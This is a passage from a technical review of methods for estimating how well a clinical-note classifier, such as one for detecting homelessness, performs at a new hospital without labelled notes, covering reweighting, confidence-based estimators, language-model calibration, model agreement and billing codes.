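Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays across the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. They used real patients but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the right answer. In the simulation, older patients were more likely to have the outcome and less likely to have a label.

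The combined method had the least bias across the three hospitals, but its advantage in overall error was less clear. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for selection did about as well at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

The team then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The methods sometimes gave very different answers. For a blood marker of heart strain, correcting only for selection gave a much lower estimated error at two of the hospitals than the combined method. The team could not check which estimate was right because the untested patients' results are unknown.

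In further simulations, every method became biased when something missing from the record affected both the outcome and the chance of having a label. The same happened when the outcome became more or less likely for patients with the same features. The eICU models also used facts such as age, weight and type of unit, so these tests provide little evidence about notes.

### When the target hospital shares only averages

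Privacy rules may prevent the target hospital from sharing even unlabelled notes, but it may still be able to share averages. In the three-kind example, two percentages would be enough to determine all three weights.

*Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. The method searches for weights that make the source patients' averages match the target's. Many sets of weights usually work, so it uses the one closest to equal weights. It then calculates the AUC or another measure on the weighted source patients.

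In simulations, the AUC was about 0.84 at the source and 0.73 at the target. The estimates were off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between features were the same in both places, and by 0.043 when they were very different. Averages cannot reveal a difference in correlations. For example, a hospital could report that 10% of its notes mention a motel and 10% mention a job loss without revealing how many mention both.

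El-Hay and Yanover also used British primary care records and published averages to estimate how well existing stroke risk scores would perform in other databases. For the ATRIA score, the estimate's confidence interval included the actual AUC in three of six databases. In two others, the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the AUC in the British records was.

A later benchmark gave more mixed results. El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, trained models on five large US databases to predict problems such as seizures and fractures in patients treated for depression. Some models used only age and sex, and others added 84 facts about medical history. For most of the larger models, the estimated AUC was closer than the source AUC to the actual AUC. For some of the age-and-sex models, it was further away.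 In some of these cases, the method had given no estimate for the larger model because the data failed its checks, which suggests that the populations differed in ways that age and sex did not show.

Those checks are useful because the databases overlapped little. In one, 97% of patients were 65 or older, compared with 0.7% in another, and weighting can't make a handful of older patients a reliable sample. The program also gives no estimate if the weighted averages still differ too much from the target's. El-Hay and colleagues suggest using the method to rule out poor models early, but expect that a test at the new site will usually still be needed.

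These studies generally used separate averages for patients with and without the outcome. A hospital without labels cannot supply these, because it does not know which patients had the outcome. El-Hay and colleagues say the method can also use averages for all patients together, but those contain less information. All of the tests used coded data rather than notes.

### Why text makes weighting difficult

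Two common reasons importance weighting fails are that the populations barely overlap and that the data have too many dimensions (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021, *Mandoline*). Clinical notes have both problems.

If every source note had a letterhead and no note from the new hospital did, a perfect site model would identify each note's origin with certainty. Every source note would then have a density ratio of zero, so the reweighted average would include no notes.

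In practice, a site model rarely separates the hospitals perfectly. Near-perfect separation can be worse because it produces an estimate that looks usable. If ten of the 1,000 source notes lost their letterhead during copying, they might each get a weight of 99 while the rest get 0.01. The effective sample size would be about 10, and those ten notes would determine nearly the whole result.

Removing letterheads, placeholders and template headings helps, but many small differences can have the same effect. Suppose each of several words appears in 50% of source notes and 60% of target notes, independently of the others. A note's density ratio is then 1.2 for each word it contains multiplied by 0.8 for each word it lacks. With enough notes, the labels keep the following share of their value:

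| Number of such words | Effective share of the labels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 68% |
| 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 2% |

No single word in this example would worry an analyst, and real notes contain thousands of words. Embeddings have fewer dimensions than a vocabulary, but they can still reveal which hospital a record came from, as Zhang and Li found for patient records.

Analysts often cap extreme weights, but Chen and colleagues point out that this does not address their cause. Capping can also hide the problem by making a biased estimate look more precise. Take the 200 labels with an effective sample size of 66, and suppose that all are cases and the 20 with a weight of 10 have indirect wording. If the classifier detects 60% of those 20 and 97.5% of the others, the weighted sensitivity is 0.78. Capping the weights at 3 raises the effective sample size to 160, but it also raises the estimated sensitivity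 to 0.88, which is 0.10 too high.

### Weighting on fewer features

*Mandoline* reweights the source data using only features that matter for the task. The user writes simple yes-or-no rules, such as whether a sentence contains "not", and the method calculates density ratios from the answers instead of from the full text. It can also allow for rules that are sometimes wrong. It was tested on text and image tasks, none of which involved clinical notes. Its estimation error was as low as a third of that of standard weighting when the rules captured the whole shift, and as low as half when they missed part of it. In one test on sentiment, it closely estimated drops in accuracy of up to 23 percentage points.

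To reweight labels for homelessness, a clinician might choose features such as the type of note, the department, and whether the note mentions a shelter, a motel or staying with friends. A current language model could record these features for every note at both hospitals. With so few features, extreme weights are unlikely, and a clinician can check whether each weight is plausible.

The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how complete the list is. Suppose an extra 1% of the target's notes call the patient "undomiciled", the classifier misses all of them, and the word isn't on the list. The analyst would count these notes as having no sign of a housing problem. The estimated sensitivity would still be 0.83, but the true figure would be 53.4 / 74 = 0.72. Comparing the two hospitals' vocabularies before choosing the features would reduce this risk.

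The analyst can also check the weights by comparing flag rates, which were not used to compute them. If the weighted source notes have a flag rate of 12% and the target's is 6.7%, the features leave out an important difference between the hospitals. A match is weaker evidence that the weights are right, because the same flag rate can be reproduced with different prevalences. The three-kind example and the prevalence correction both match the target's flag rate, but the prevalence is 6.4% in the first and 2% in the second.

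The analyst can also weight only on the classifier's score. Letterheads and rare words then matter only if they change the score, and the weights are easy to calculate because each note is reduced to a single number. But the analyst has to assume that notes with the same score have the same chance of being cases at both hospitals. This assumption can fail under covariate shift, as in the motel example, and it fails more badly when the condition becomes rarer. If prevalence drops from 20% to 2%, a note with a score of 0.80 has only a 25% chance of being a case, but weighting on the score would still treat that chance as 80%.

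## Can the classifier's own confidence reveal its accuracy?

Most classifiers produce a probability for every note, so a target hospital can collect 50,000 of them without labelling any notes. The classifier's confidence in a note is the probability of the label it chose. If it gives a note a 30% chance of being a case, it leaves the note unflagged with 70% confidence. Several methods estimate accuracy from these confidences. Like every method without target labels, they need an assumption. They assume that notes with a given confidence are classified correctly about as often at both hospitals.

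### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy at the target hospital is the classifier's average confidence over all the notes there. If its probabilities are calibrated at that hospital, the classifier is right on 70% of the notes with a confidence of 0.70 and on 95% of those with a confidence of 0.95, so the average confidence equals the accuracy. The last column of the table shows an overconfident classifier that chooses the same labels but squares the odds, turning 4 to 1 into 16 to 1.

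| Note | Chance of being a case | Label chosen | Confidence, calibrated | Confidence, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Case | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| B | 0.80 | Case | 0.80 | 0.941 |
| C | 0.30 | Not a case | 0.70 | 0.845 |
| D | 0.10 | Not a case | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| E | 0.05 | Not a case | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| Average | | | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Over many notes like these, both classifiers would be right 86% of the time, but the overconfident one would lead the hospital to expect 95%.

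Calibrated probabilities also give estimates of sensitivity and PPV. The five probabilities add up to 2.2 expected cases, and the two flagged notes account for 1.75 of them. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 1.75 / 2.2 = 0.80, and the estimated PPV is 1.75 / 2 = 0.88.

If only the mix of notes changes between hospitals, average confidence can replace importance weighting. The invented classifier is right on 83% of source notes with plain words, 74% of notes about staying with friends and 100% of the rest. Suppose its average confidence on each kind of note equals its accuracy on that kind. At the target hospital, these kinds make up 5%, 6% and 89% of notes, so its average confidence is 0.976. This implies an error of 0.024, the same as the importance-weighted estimate, without needing density ratios.

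Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every log odds by one number chosen on labelled notes from the source hospital. Dividing by 2 would correct the last column of the table. But a correction that works at the source may fail elsewhere. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), recalibration reduced the gap between predicted and observed risk of kidney disease to 0.000 on the original data. On a second group of patients, the gap exceeded 0.68 for all five models. The researchers chose a very different group as a stress test, so calibration should worsen less in most moves between hospitals.

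A change in prevalence also breaks calibration. Suppose the invented classifier's confidence is exactly right at the source, at 0.82 for every flagged note and 0.974 for every unflagged one. Its average confidence at the target would be 0.964, but its accuracy would be 0.949 if only prevalence had changed. Adjusting the probabilities for the new prevalence first, as the EM method does, would correct the average, but this assumes label shift.

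### Two corrections that use the source labels

Two methods from before 2025 use the source labels to correct the estimate. Difference of confidences starts from the source accuracy and assumes that accuracy changes by as much as average confidence does:

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy + average target confidence − average source confidence

The invented classifier's accuracy at the source is 0.94. If its average confidence is 0.97 there and 0.93 at the target, its estimated accuracy at the target is 0.94 + 0.93 − 0.97 = 0.90. The method subtracts the 0.03 overconfidence measured at the source from the average confidence at the target, so the estimate is off by however much overconfidence differs between the two hospitals.

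Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced alongside their impossibility result, uses a cut-off:

1. The analyst ranks the source notes by confidence and chooses the cut-off above which the share of notes equals the source accuracy. The invented classifier is right on 940 of 1,000 notes, so the cut-off falls just below the 940th note, at a confidence of 0.72, say.
2. The analyst counts the target notes above the same cut-off. If 46,000 of the 50,000 have a confidence above 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 0.92.

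The number of notes above the cut-off has to match the number the classifier gets right, but they don't have to be the same notes. For a classifier with two labels, temperature scaling does not change the estimate, because it leaves the notes in the same order.

Garg and colleagues tested the methods mostly on images, but also on two text collections using a small fine-tuned language model. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

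| Method | Product reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8.0 | 16.8 |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences after temperature scaling | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence after temperature scaling | 1.6 | 7.1 |

Average thresholded confidence was the most accurate method on both, but an error of 7 points is too large for a homelessness classifier, because a small difference in accuracy can accompany a large difference in positive predictive value (PPV). For the invented target, the label shift and covariate shift estimates differ by only 1.5 points in accuracy but by 55 points in PPV.

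The method did worse when the target contained new varieties of a familiar category. In four image tests of this kind, its average error ranged from 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 points when the varieties were familiar. Clinical notes could pose the same problem if the target hospital sees homeless patients whose circumstances don't appear in the source notes.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the method is exact in a simple artificial problem. The classifier uses one feature that always indicates the right label and another that tends to occur with that label, as a template heading might occur with homelessness. The estimate stays correct however much the second feature's link to the label weakens. But if the first feature becomes less pronounced in the target data, so that even clear examples look more borderline, the estimate is too high.

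A drop in prevalence can make this method inaccurate too. Suppose the 60 source notes below the cut-off are 36 cases (18% of all cases) and 24 non-cases (3% of all non-cases). The classifier also makes 60 errors, but on 10% of the cases and 5% of the non-cases. At a prevalence of 2%, only 3.3% of notes would fall below the cut-off, so the method would estimate an accuracy of 0.967, while the true accuracy would be 0.949.

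### Calibrating each label separately

A classifier can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for each label. Suppose the invented classifier has a confidence of 0.76 for every note it flags and 0.99 for every note it doesn't. Its average confidence at the source is 0.94, the same as its accuracy, so an overall check shows no problem. But it is underconfident about the rare label, since 82% of its flags are correct, and overconfident about the common one, since 97.4% of the unflagged notes are classified correctly. When the flag rate falls to 6.7%, these errors no longer cancel, and the average confidence rises to 0.975.

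MOVAL estimates performance without target labels and corrects each predicted label separately. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends temperature scaling, difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence to give each predicted label its own temperature, correction or cut-off. MOVAL then averages the results of three methods. With separate corrections, the estimate for the invented target would fall from 0.975 to 0.964. It would still be too high under label shift, because the correction for flags comes from the source, where 82% of flags are right.

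MOVAL is designed for medical images, mainly for cases where a hospital uses a different scanner. The tests covered images of everyday objects and skin lesions under 197 conditions. Only seven of these, the skin-lesion datasets from other institutions, were real changes of site. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points.

| Measure | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
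| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| PPV | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The error in the accuracy estimates fell by 36.4%, but estimates of the measures that matter most for a rare condition were still typically off by 16 points for sensitivity and 24 points for PPV. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise treating the PPV estimate as only a rough indication when cases are very rare or prevalence has changed, and confirming it with a modest labelled sample.

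MOVAL handles a change in prevalence better than the older methods, but not well. When the test images came only from the two rarest of ten categories, separate calibration reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points. The team says MOVAL works best when the labels mean the same thing at both sites and the patients are similar.

Li, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) that a classifier's biases affect its confidence as well as its labels. Their method, FRAP, therefore combines the classifier's probabilities with those of a large general-purpose model, giving more weight to whichever is more confident about an example. It then estimates accuracy from how closely the classifier matches this combined reference, using a cut-off set on source data.

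FRAP's average error was 6.53 points, slightly lower than the next-best method's 6.72. With a different general-purpose model, FRAP's error rose to 7.32 points. FRAP assumes covariate shift, and its tests, like MOVAL's, included no text.

### SUDO and the oncology notes

Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, tested their method on clinical notes. The method, called SUDO (short for pseudo-label discrepancy), checks whether target notes with similar scores behave more like cases or more like non-cases. It has five steps:

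1. Run the classifier on the target notes to get a score for each.
2. Divide the scores into intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.
3. Take a sample of notes from one interval and temporarily label them all as non-cases. Add an equal number of true cases from the labelled source notes.
4. Train a new, simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. Test the new classifier on other labelled source notes. Then repeat steps 3 to 5 with the target notes labelled as cases and the source notes drawn from the non-cases.

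The difference between the two test results is the SUDO value. Suppose the new classifier has an AUC of 0.90 when the sampled notes stand in for non-cases and 0.60 when they stand in for cases. The sample evidently resembles real non-cases, so most of its notes are probably non-cases. If the two AUCs were 0.75 and 0.73, the interval would probably contain a mixture, and the hospital should send those notes to a human reviewer.

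The oncology experiment used notes from about 280 US cancer clinics in a database run by the company Flatiron Health. The classifier predicted performance status, a score from 0 to 5 for how far illness limits a patient's daily life. Scores of 0 and 1 counted as low (fairly healthy) and 2 to 4 as high. The classifier's inputs were counts of common word pairs such as "normal activity" and "cannot carry". Its AUC on held-out labelled notes was 0.93.

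Kiyasseh and colleagues first applied SUDO to the labelled notes, where they could check its results against the true labels. Across the score intervals, the SUDO value and the true share of high-status patients had an absolute correlation of 0.95. These notes came from the same population as the training notes, so the result does not show how well SUDO works at another hospital.

They then applied it to 33,618 samples of notes with no recorded performance status. SUDO's results suggested that notes scoring below 0.2 mostly belonged to the low group and notes scoring above 0.5 to the high group. They had no labels to test this, so they looked at how long patients survived after starting their first treatment.

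| Group | Median survival, status predicted | Median survival, status recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Low (healthier) | 1.87 years | 2.07 years |
| High (sicker) | 0.68 years | 0.95 years |

The two predicted groups differed as expected, and the correlation between SUDO values and median survival across ten intervals was 0.97. This is only an indirect check, because survival also depends on cancer type and treatment. The classifier's raw scores would probably also correlate with survival if they ranked patients well, so the check does not show how much SUDO adds to those scores.

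Tests on other data give some evidence of what SUDO adds. The team trained a model on product reviews for too long, which made its scores more extreme, and SUDO still tracked the true share of positive reviews. SUDO also correctly ranked two skin-lesion models on images from a new source, where their AUCs were 0.67 and 0.56.

SUDO ranks groups of predictions by reliability but does not produce an accuracy figure. A value of 0.30 does not mean that 30%, or any other particular share, of an interval's notes are cases. SUDO cannot assess a single note because it needs enough notes from each interval to train a classifier. With small samples, the sign of its value is unstable for mixed intervals. In one interval, the value was 0.05 with 50 notes and −0.05 with 200.

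SUDO also depends on good source labels. In simulated data, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33 when the researchers randomly reversed half of the held-out labels. That test is extreme because labels with so much noise contain almost no information. A few mistakes should do much less harm. Large changes in how cases and non-cases are distributed at the target also made SUDO less useful.

### How language models express confidence

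A prompted language model has no single confidence score. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), one kind of confidence can be well calibrated in a model while another is not. A hospital can get a figure in three main ways:

- **Token probability.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. If the probability is 0.72 for "yes" and 0.18 for "no", the confidence in "yes" is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.
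- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model to add a figure to its answer, such as "90% sure".
- **Repeated sampling.** The hospital runs the same prompt several times with some randomness. If eight of ten answers are "yes", the confidence is 0.80.

Stated confidence tends to bunch at a few round values, which can leave average thresholded confidence without a suitable cut-off. If a model outputs 95% for 900 source notes and 90% for the other 100, the share above any cut-off is 0, 0.90 or 1, so no cut-off can match an accuracy of 0.94. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) spreads the values out by averaging over the probabilities of the digits the model could have output. In one test, this let users reach 98% accuracy by rejecting the 28.1% of examples with the lowest confidence, down from 39.7%.

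Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues measured open models' token probabilities on real hospital records in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026). They asked the models 1,664 multiple-choice questions about 183 patients, all of whom had been screened or treated for breast cancer in one hospital region. Most of their records were in Finnish. The table shows each model's average confidence, calculated by adding its reported bias to its accuracy.

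| Model | True accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.957 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.937 | 0.744 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.725 | 0.839 |

A hospital that relied on average confidence would have rated Gemma-3-4B slightly above Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama made less than a sixth as many errors. MedGemma-4B's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but only because overconfidence on some answers offset underconfidence on others. With a different mix of questions, the two might not cancel out. Difference of confidences would correct all five averages for this hospital region, but the study did not test whether the same corrections work in another region.

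The study left DeepSeek's R1 models out of this comparison because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Many current models do the same, so a hospital may have to rely on stated confidence or repeated sampling.

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on published case reports from seven diagnostic categories and averaged the results over six small open models. In the last column, AUC is the probability that a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one.

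| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUC for spotting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Agreement across eight versions of the prompt | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Token probability had the worst calibration but was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its average confidence would therefore be a poor estimate of accuracy, but it could still help a hospital decide which notes to review. Repeated sampling produced the most accurate answers of the four methods, at 77%, but its confidence was little better than chance at identifying errors, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The researchers also sampled with low randomness, which makes repeated answers more likely to agree.

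The paper's own method has the model write invented descriptions of each diagnosis, then uses embeddings to compare them with the real case. Its AUC for spotting errors was 0.92. But on one of the six models, a much simpler classifier built on the same embeddings and calibrated with some labelled cases reached 0.95, so the embeddings may account for much of the improvement.

Other studies disagree about which kind of confidence is best. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence on medical exam questions, but it tested models that are now outdated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which kind ranks higher can depend on how researchers measure calibration, even for identical answers. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving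 arising from inflexible reasoning* used repeated sampling and found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident.

The prompt also affects a model's confidence. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested models on identifying where in the brain a patient's seizures began. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised average confidence by about 14%, and adding an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. A hospital that rewrites the prompt therefore needs a new confidence cut-off and new labels to set it.

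Language models can also be miscalibrated for one particular label. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* used a GPT model to predict deaths from intensive-care notes in MIMIC-III. The researchers gave each prediction a set of possible outcomes that was meant to include the true one 90% of the time. The sets met that target overall but fell well short for patients who survived, and the model was overconfident in some of its wrong predictions.

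None of these studies measured a language model's calibration on notes from one hospital and then checked it on labelled notes from another.

### When accuracy falls and confidence does not

Average confidence can only reflect a problem that changes the classifier's scores. If the target hospital has more ambiguous notes of a familiar kind, the scores usually become less extreme and the accuracy estimate correctly falls. Unfamiliar words may not change the scores this way. For example, a classifier that has not learned the word "undomiciled" could miss half of the homeless patients while its average confidence stayed the same.

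Changing the labelling rule doesn't change the classifier's scores, so the narrower definition of homelessness would lower the invented classifier's PPV but not its confidence. Random mistakes by the target hospital's reviewers would similarly lower measured accuracy without changing confidence. In an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.94 has a measured accuracy of about 0.85 when 10% of the labels are reversed at random.

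| Method | Change it can tolerate | Change that can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | A new mix of notes, if each kind stays calibrated | Overconfidence, new prevalence |
| Difference of confidences | The same, plus a constant over- or underconfidence | Overconfidence that differs between hospitals |
| Average thresholded confidence | The same, plus overconfidence that keeps notes in the same order | New prevalence, unfamiliar kinds of case |
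| MOVAL | New equipment, some change in prevalence | A different patient population, very rare cases |
| FRAP | A new mix of inputs | Errors that the general-purpose model shares |
| SUDO | Overconfidence, unequal numbers of cases and non-cases | Noisy source labels, cases or non-cases that look very different |

All six methods can give misleading results when the labelling rule changes, because they rely on the source hospital or the models themselves for the meaning of the labels. SUDO tests the target notes directly, but it evaluates them using the source hospital's labels. It would therefore produce the same values for the hypothetical hospitals North and South, whose notes are identical but whose true labels differ.

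## Can other models or billing codes stand in for human labels?

A target hospital can also compare the classifier's labels with a second set that costs little to produce, such as labels from billing codes, other classifiers or a stronger language model. The second set also contains mistakes, so the comparison measures agreement, not accuracy. How well agreement indicates accuracy depends on whether both sets are wrong about the same notes.

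### Accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose three classifiers label the same notes. Their errors are independent, and each classifier is as likely to be wrong about a case as about a non-case. The earlier formula for agreement with an imperfect reference standard then applies to any two of them, with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Let c be twice the agreement rate minus one. The equation then becomes c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and the other two pairs give similar equations. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the second and third classifiers, which leaves:

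a₁ = (1 + √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)) / 2

If the first two classifiers agree on 82% of notes and each agrees with the third on 78%, the values of c are 0.64, 0.56 and 0.56. The first classifier's accuracy is (1 + √0.64) / 2 = 0.90. The same calculation, which uses no human labels, gives 0.90 for the second and 0.85 for the third.

Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, derive this formula for people paid to do small online tasks and add confidence intervals. They assume that everyone is right more than half the time, because three raters who were nearly always wrong would agree with each other as often as three who were nearly always right. With 50,000 notes, the 95% interval for the first classifier would be about ±0.003. That interval covers only sampling error, as it does with a very large source test.

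For a rare condition, the formula's accuracy estimate barely reflects missed cases. Suppose 2% of notes are cases, and three classifiers each have the invented classifier's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. The formula correctly gives an accuracy of 0.949. If all three found only 45% of cases instead of 90%, the estimate would fall only to 0.946.

Latent class models estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. They treat the true label as an unobserved (latent) variable and fit the error rates that best explain how often each combination of answers occurs. Three yes-or-no classifiers can produce eight combinations, whose shares must add to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence.

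Dawid and Skene published a model of this kind in 1979 for raters who make different kinds of error. It uses the EM method to alternate between estimating the true labels and estimating each rater's error rates. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if both are used in two populations with different prevalence. A hospital could use its emergency department and its clinics as the two populations, but it would have to assume that each classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

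These models still need independence, in a slightly different form. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) assumes that among cases, and separately among non-cases, one classifier's mistakes do not make another's more likely. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014), Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger prove that their estimates approach the right values under this condition. With three classifiers, finding the seven unknowns uses all seven numbers, so none are left to test the condition.

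### What shared errors do to the estimate

Two classifiers' error rates do not determine how often both are wrong about the same note. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the overlap in terms of the error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between the errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two classifiers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of notes. If the weaker classifier also makes every mistake the better one makes, both are wrong on 5% of notes.

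The table applies the agreement formula to three classifiers that are each right on exactly 90% of notes.

| Correlation between errors | Notes that a given pair both get wrong | Agreement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The estimate can even rise as accuracy falls. In the earlier example, the three classifiers had accuracies of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. Suppose 5% of the notes now contain a phrase that causes all three to misclassify the note, and nothing changes for the rest. The first classifier's accuracy drops to 0.855, but the formula's estimate rises to 0.906.

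Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open language models on true and false claims by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. For false claims, the errors had an average correlation of 0.36 when two models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%), partly because that rate also depends on each model's own error rate. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

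Larger panels of models also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right almost every time. Dawid and Skene's method recovered little of the lost accuracy.

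Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. A hospital note about a patient staying with a cousin would be similarly ambiguous.

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they are likely to pick up the same associations and gaps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. On a yes-or-no label, two wrong answers are always identical, so the relevant measure for a hospital is how often the models are wrong about the same notes.

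One model may also have been trained on another's labels. *SDoH-GPT* (2024) describes using a language model's labels to train small classifiers for social factors. A hospital that checked such a classifier against the same language model would mostly measure how well the classifier reproduced that model's labels.

### Can a model allow for shared errors?

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests share errors. The tests may measure the same substance, or they may all be less sensitive to mild disease. Text classifiers can share errors for similar reasons, since they read the same note and vague notes are harder for all of them. Ignoring these shared errors can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence.

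An analyst can add terms for the dependence, but each one is another unknown. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer. Three classifiers supply just enough numbers to estimate the model without any of these terms. Four supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves room for at most six terms. But there are 12 possible terms, because each of the six pairs of classifiers could share errors on cases and on non-cases, so the analyst has to decide in advance which pairs to treat as independent. Newer models, such as those in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe the dependence in other ways, but they cannot supply the missing information.

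Logical contradictions provide some evidence about accuracy without assuming that models make errors independently. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined agreement between classifiers with rules such as "these two labels cannot both be true" and estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four datasets. Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to set a minimum for the error that models share. To apply their method to clinical notes, researchers would ask two models whether a patient is homeless and, separately, whether the patient is not homeless. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share a mistake.

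The minimum can be far below the true figure. If two models both say a housed patient is homeless, and both reject the statement that the patient is not homeless, their answers are consistent but wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, contradictions exposed from 5% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and how their answers were read.

### When agreement tracks accuracy

Agreement between models can be useful even if their errors are not independent, provided it rises and falls with accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many neural networks on familiar and shifted data, mostly images. On many datasets, the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data fell along a straight line. When they did, the agreement rates between pairs of networks fell along nearly the same line. An analyst can draw the agreement line without labels for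 the shifted data, then use it to estimate accuracy on that data from accuracy on the familiar data.

Suppose a hospital runs several networks on both sets of notes and finds that target agreement is about 1.5 × source agreement − 0.50. A classifier with a source accuracy of 0.94 would then have an estimated target accuracy of 1.5 × 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.91. Baek and colleagues first transform the rates, which makes the lines straighter. Their estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average where the pattern held.

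This pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a collection of cancer tissue images whose training and test data come from different hospitals. Networks that were equally accurate on images from the training hospitals differed widely in accuracy on images from the new ones. The agreement rates did not form a line either, so an analyst without labels would have had a warning. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which extends the method to large pretrained models, lists Camelyon17 and a question-answering dataset among the exceptions. The two lines matched only for neural networks, so the method can't be used for keyword rules.

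A more worrying failure occurs when the models rely on the same misleading clue. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the method then systematically overestimates accuracy. If every model had learned to treat a social work heading as a sign of homelessness, and the target hospital put that heading on all its notes, the models could still agree with each other while producing many more false positives. Their agreement would also stay the same if the definition of homelessness changed.

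### Billing codes

A person with access to the patient's record assigns billing codes, so the codes might seem more independent of a text classifier than another model is. Their main weakness is that they miss many cases, as the Providence study of pregnant patients showed. O’Brien, Owen and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of ICD-10 Diagnostic Codes for Identifying Housing Instability*, checked codes from six Chicago health systems against questionnaires from a healthcare programme for homeless people. The codes identified 28.2% of the patients who had unstable housing.

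The same study reports a PPV of 98.1%, but 99.2% of the patients were unstably housed, so picking patients at random would have given a higher PPV. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how reliable the codes would be in a general hospital.

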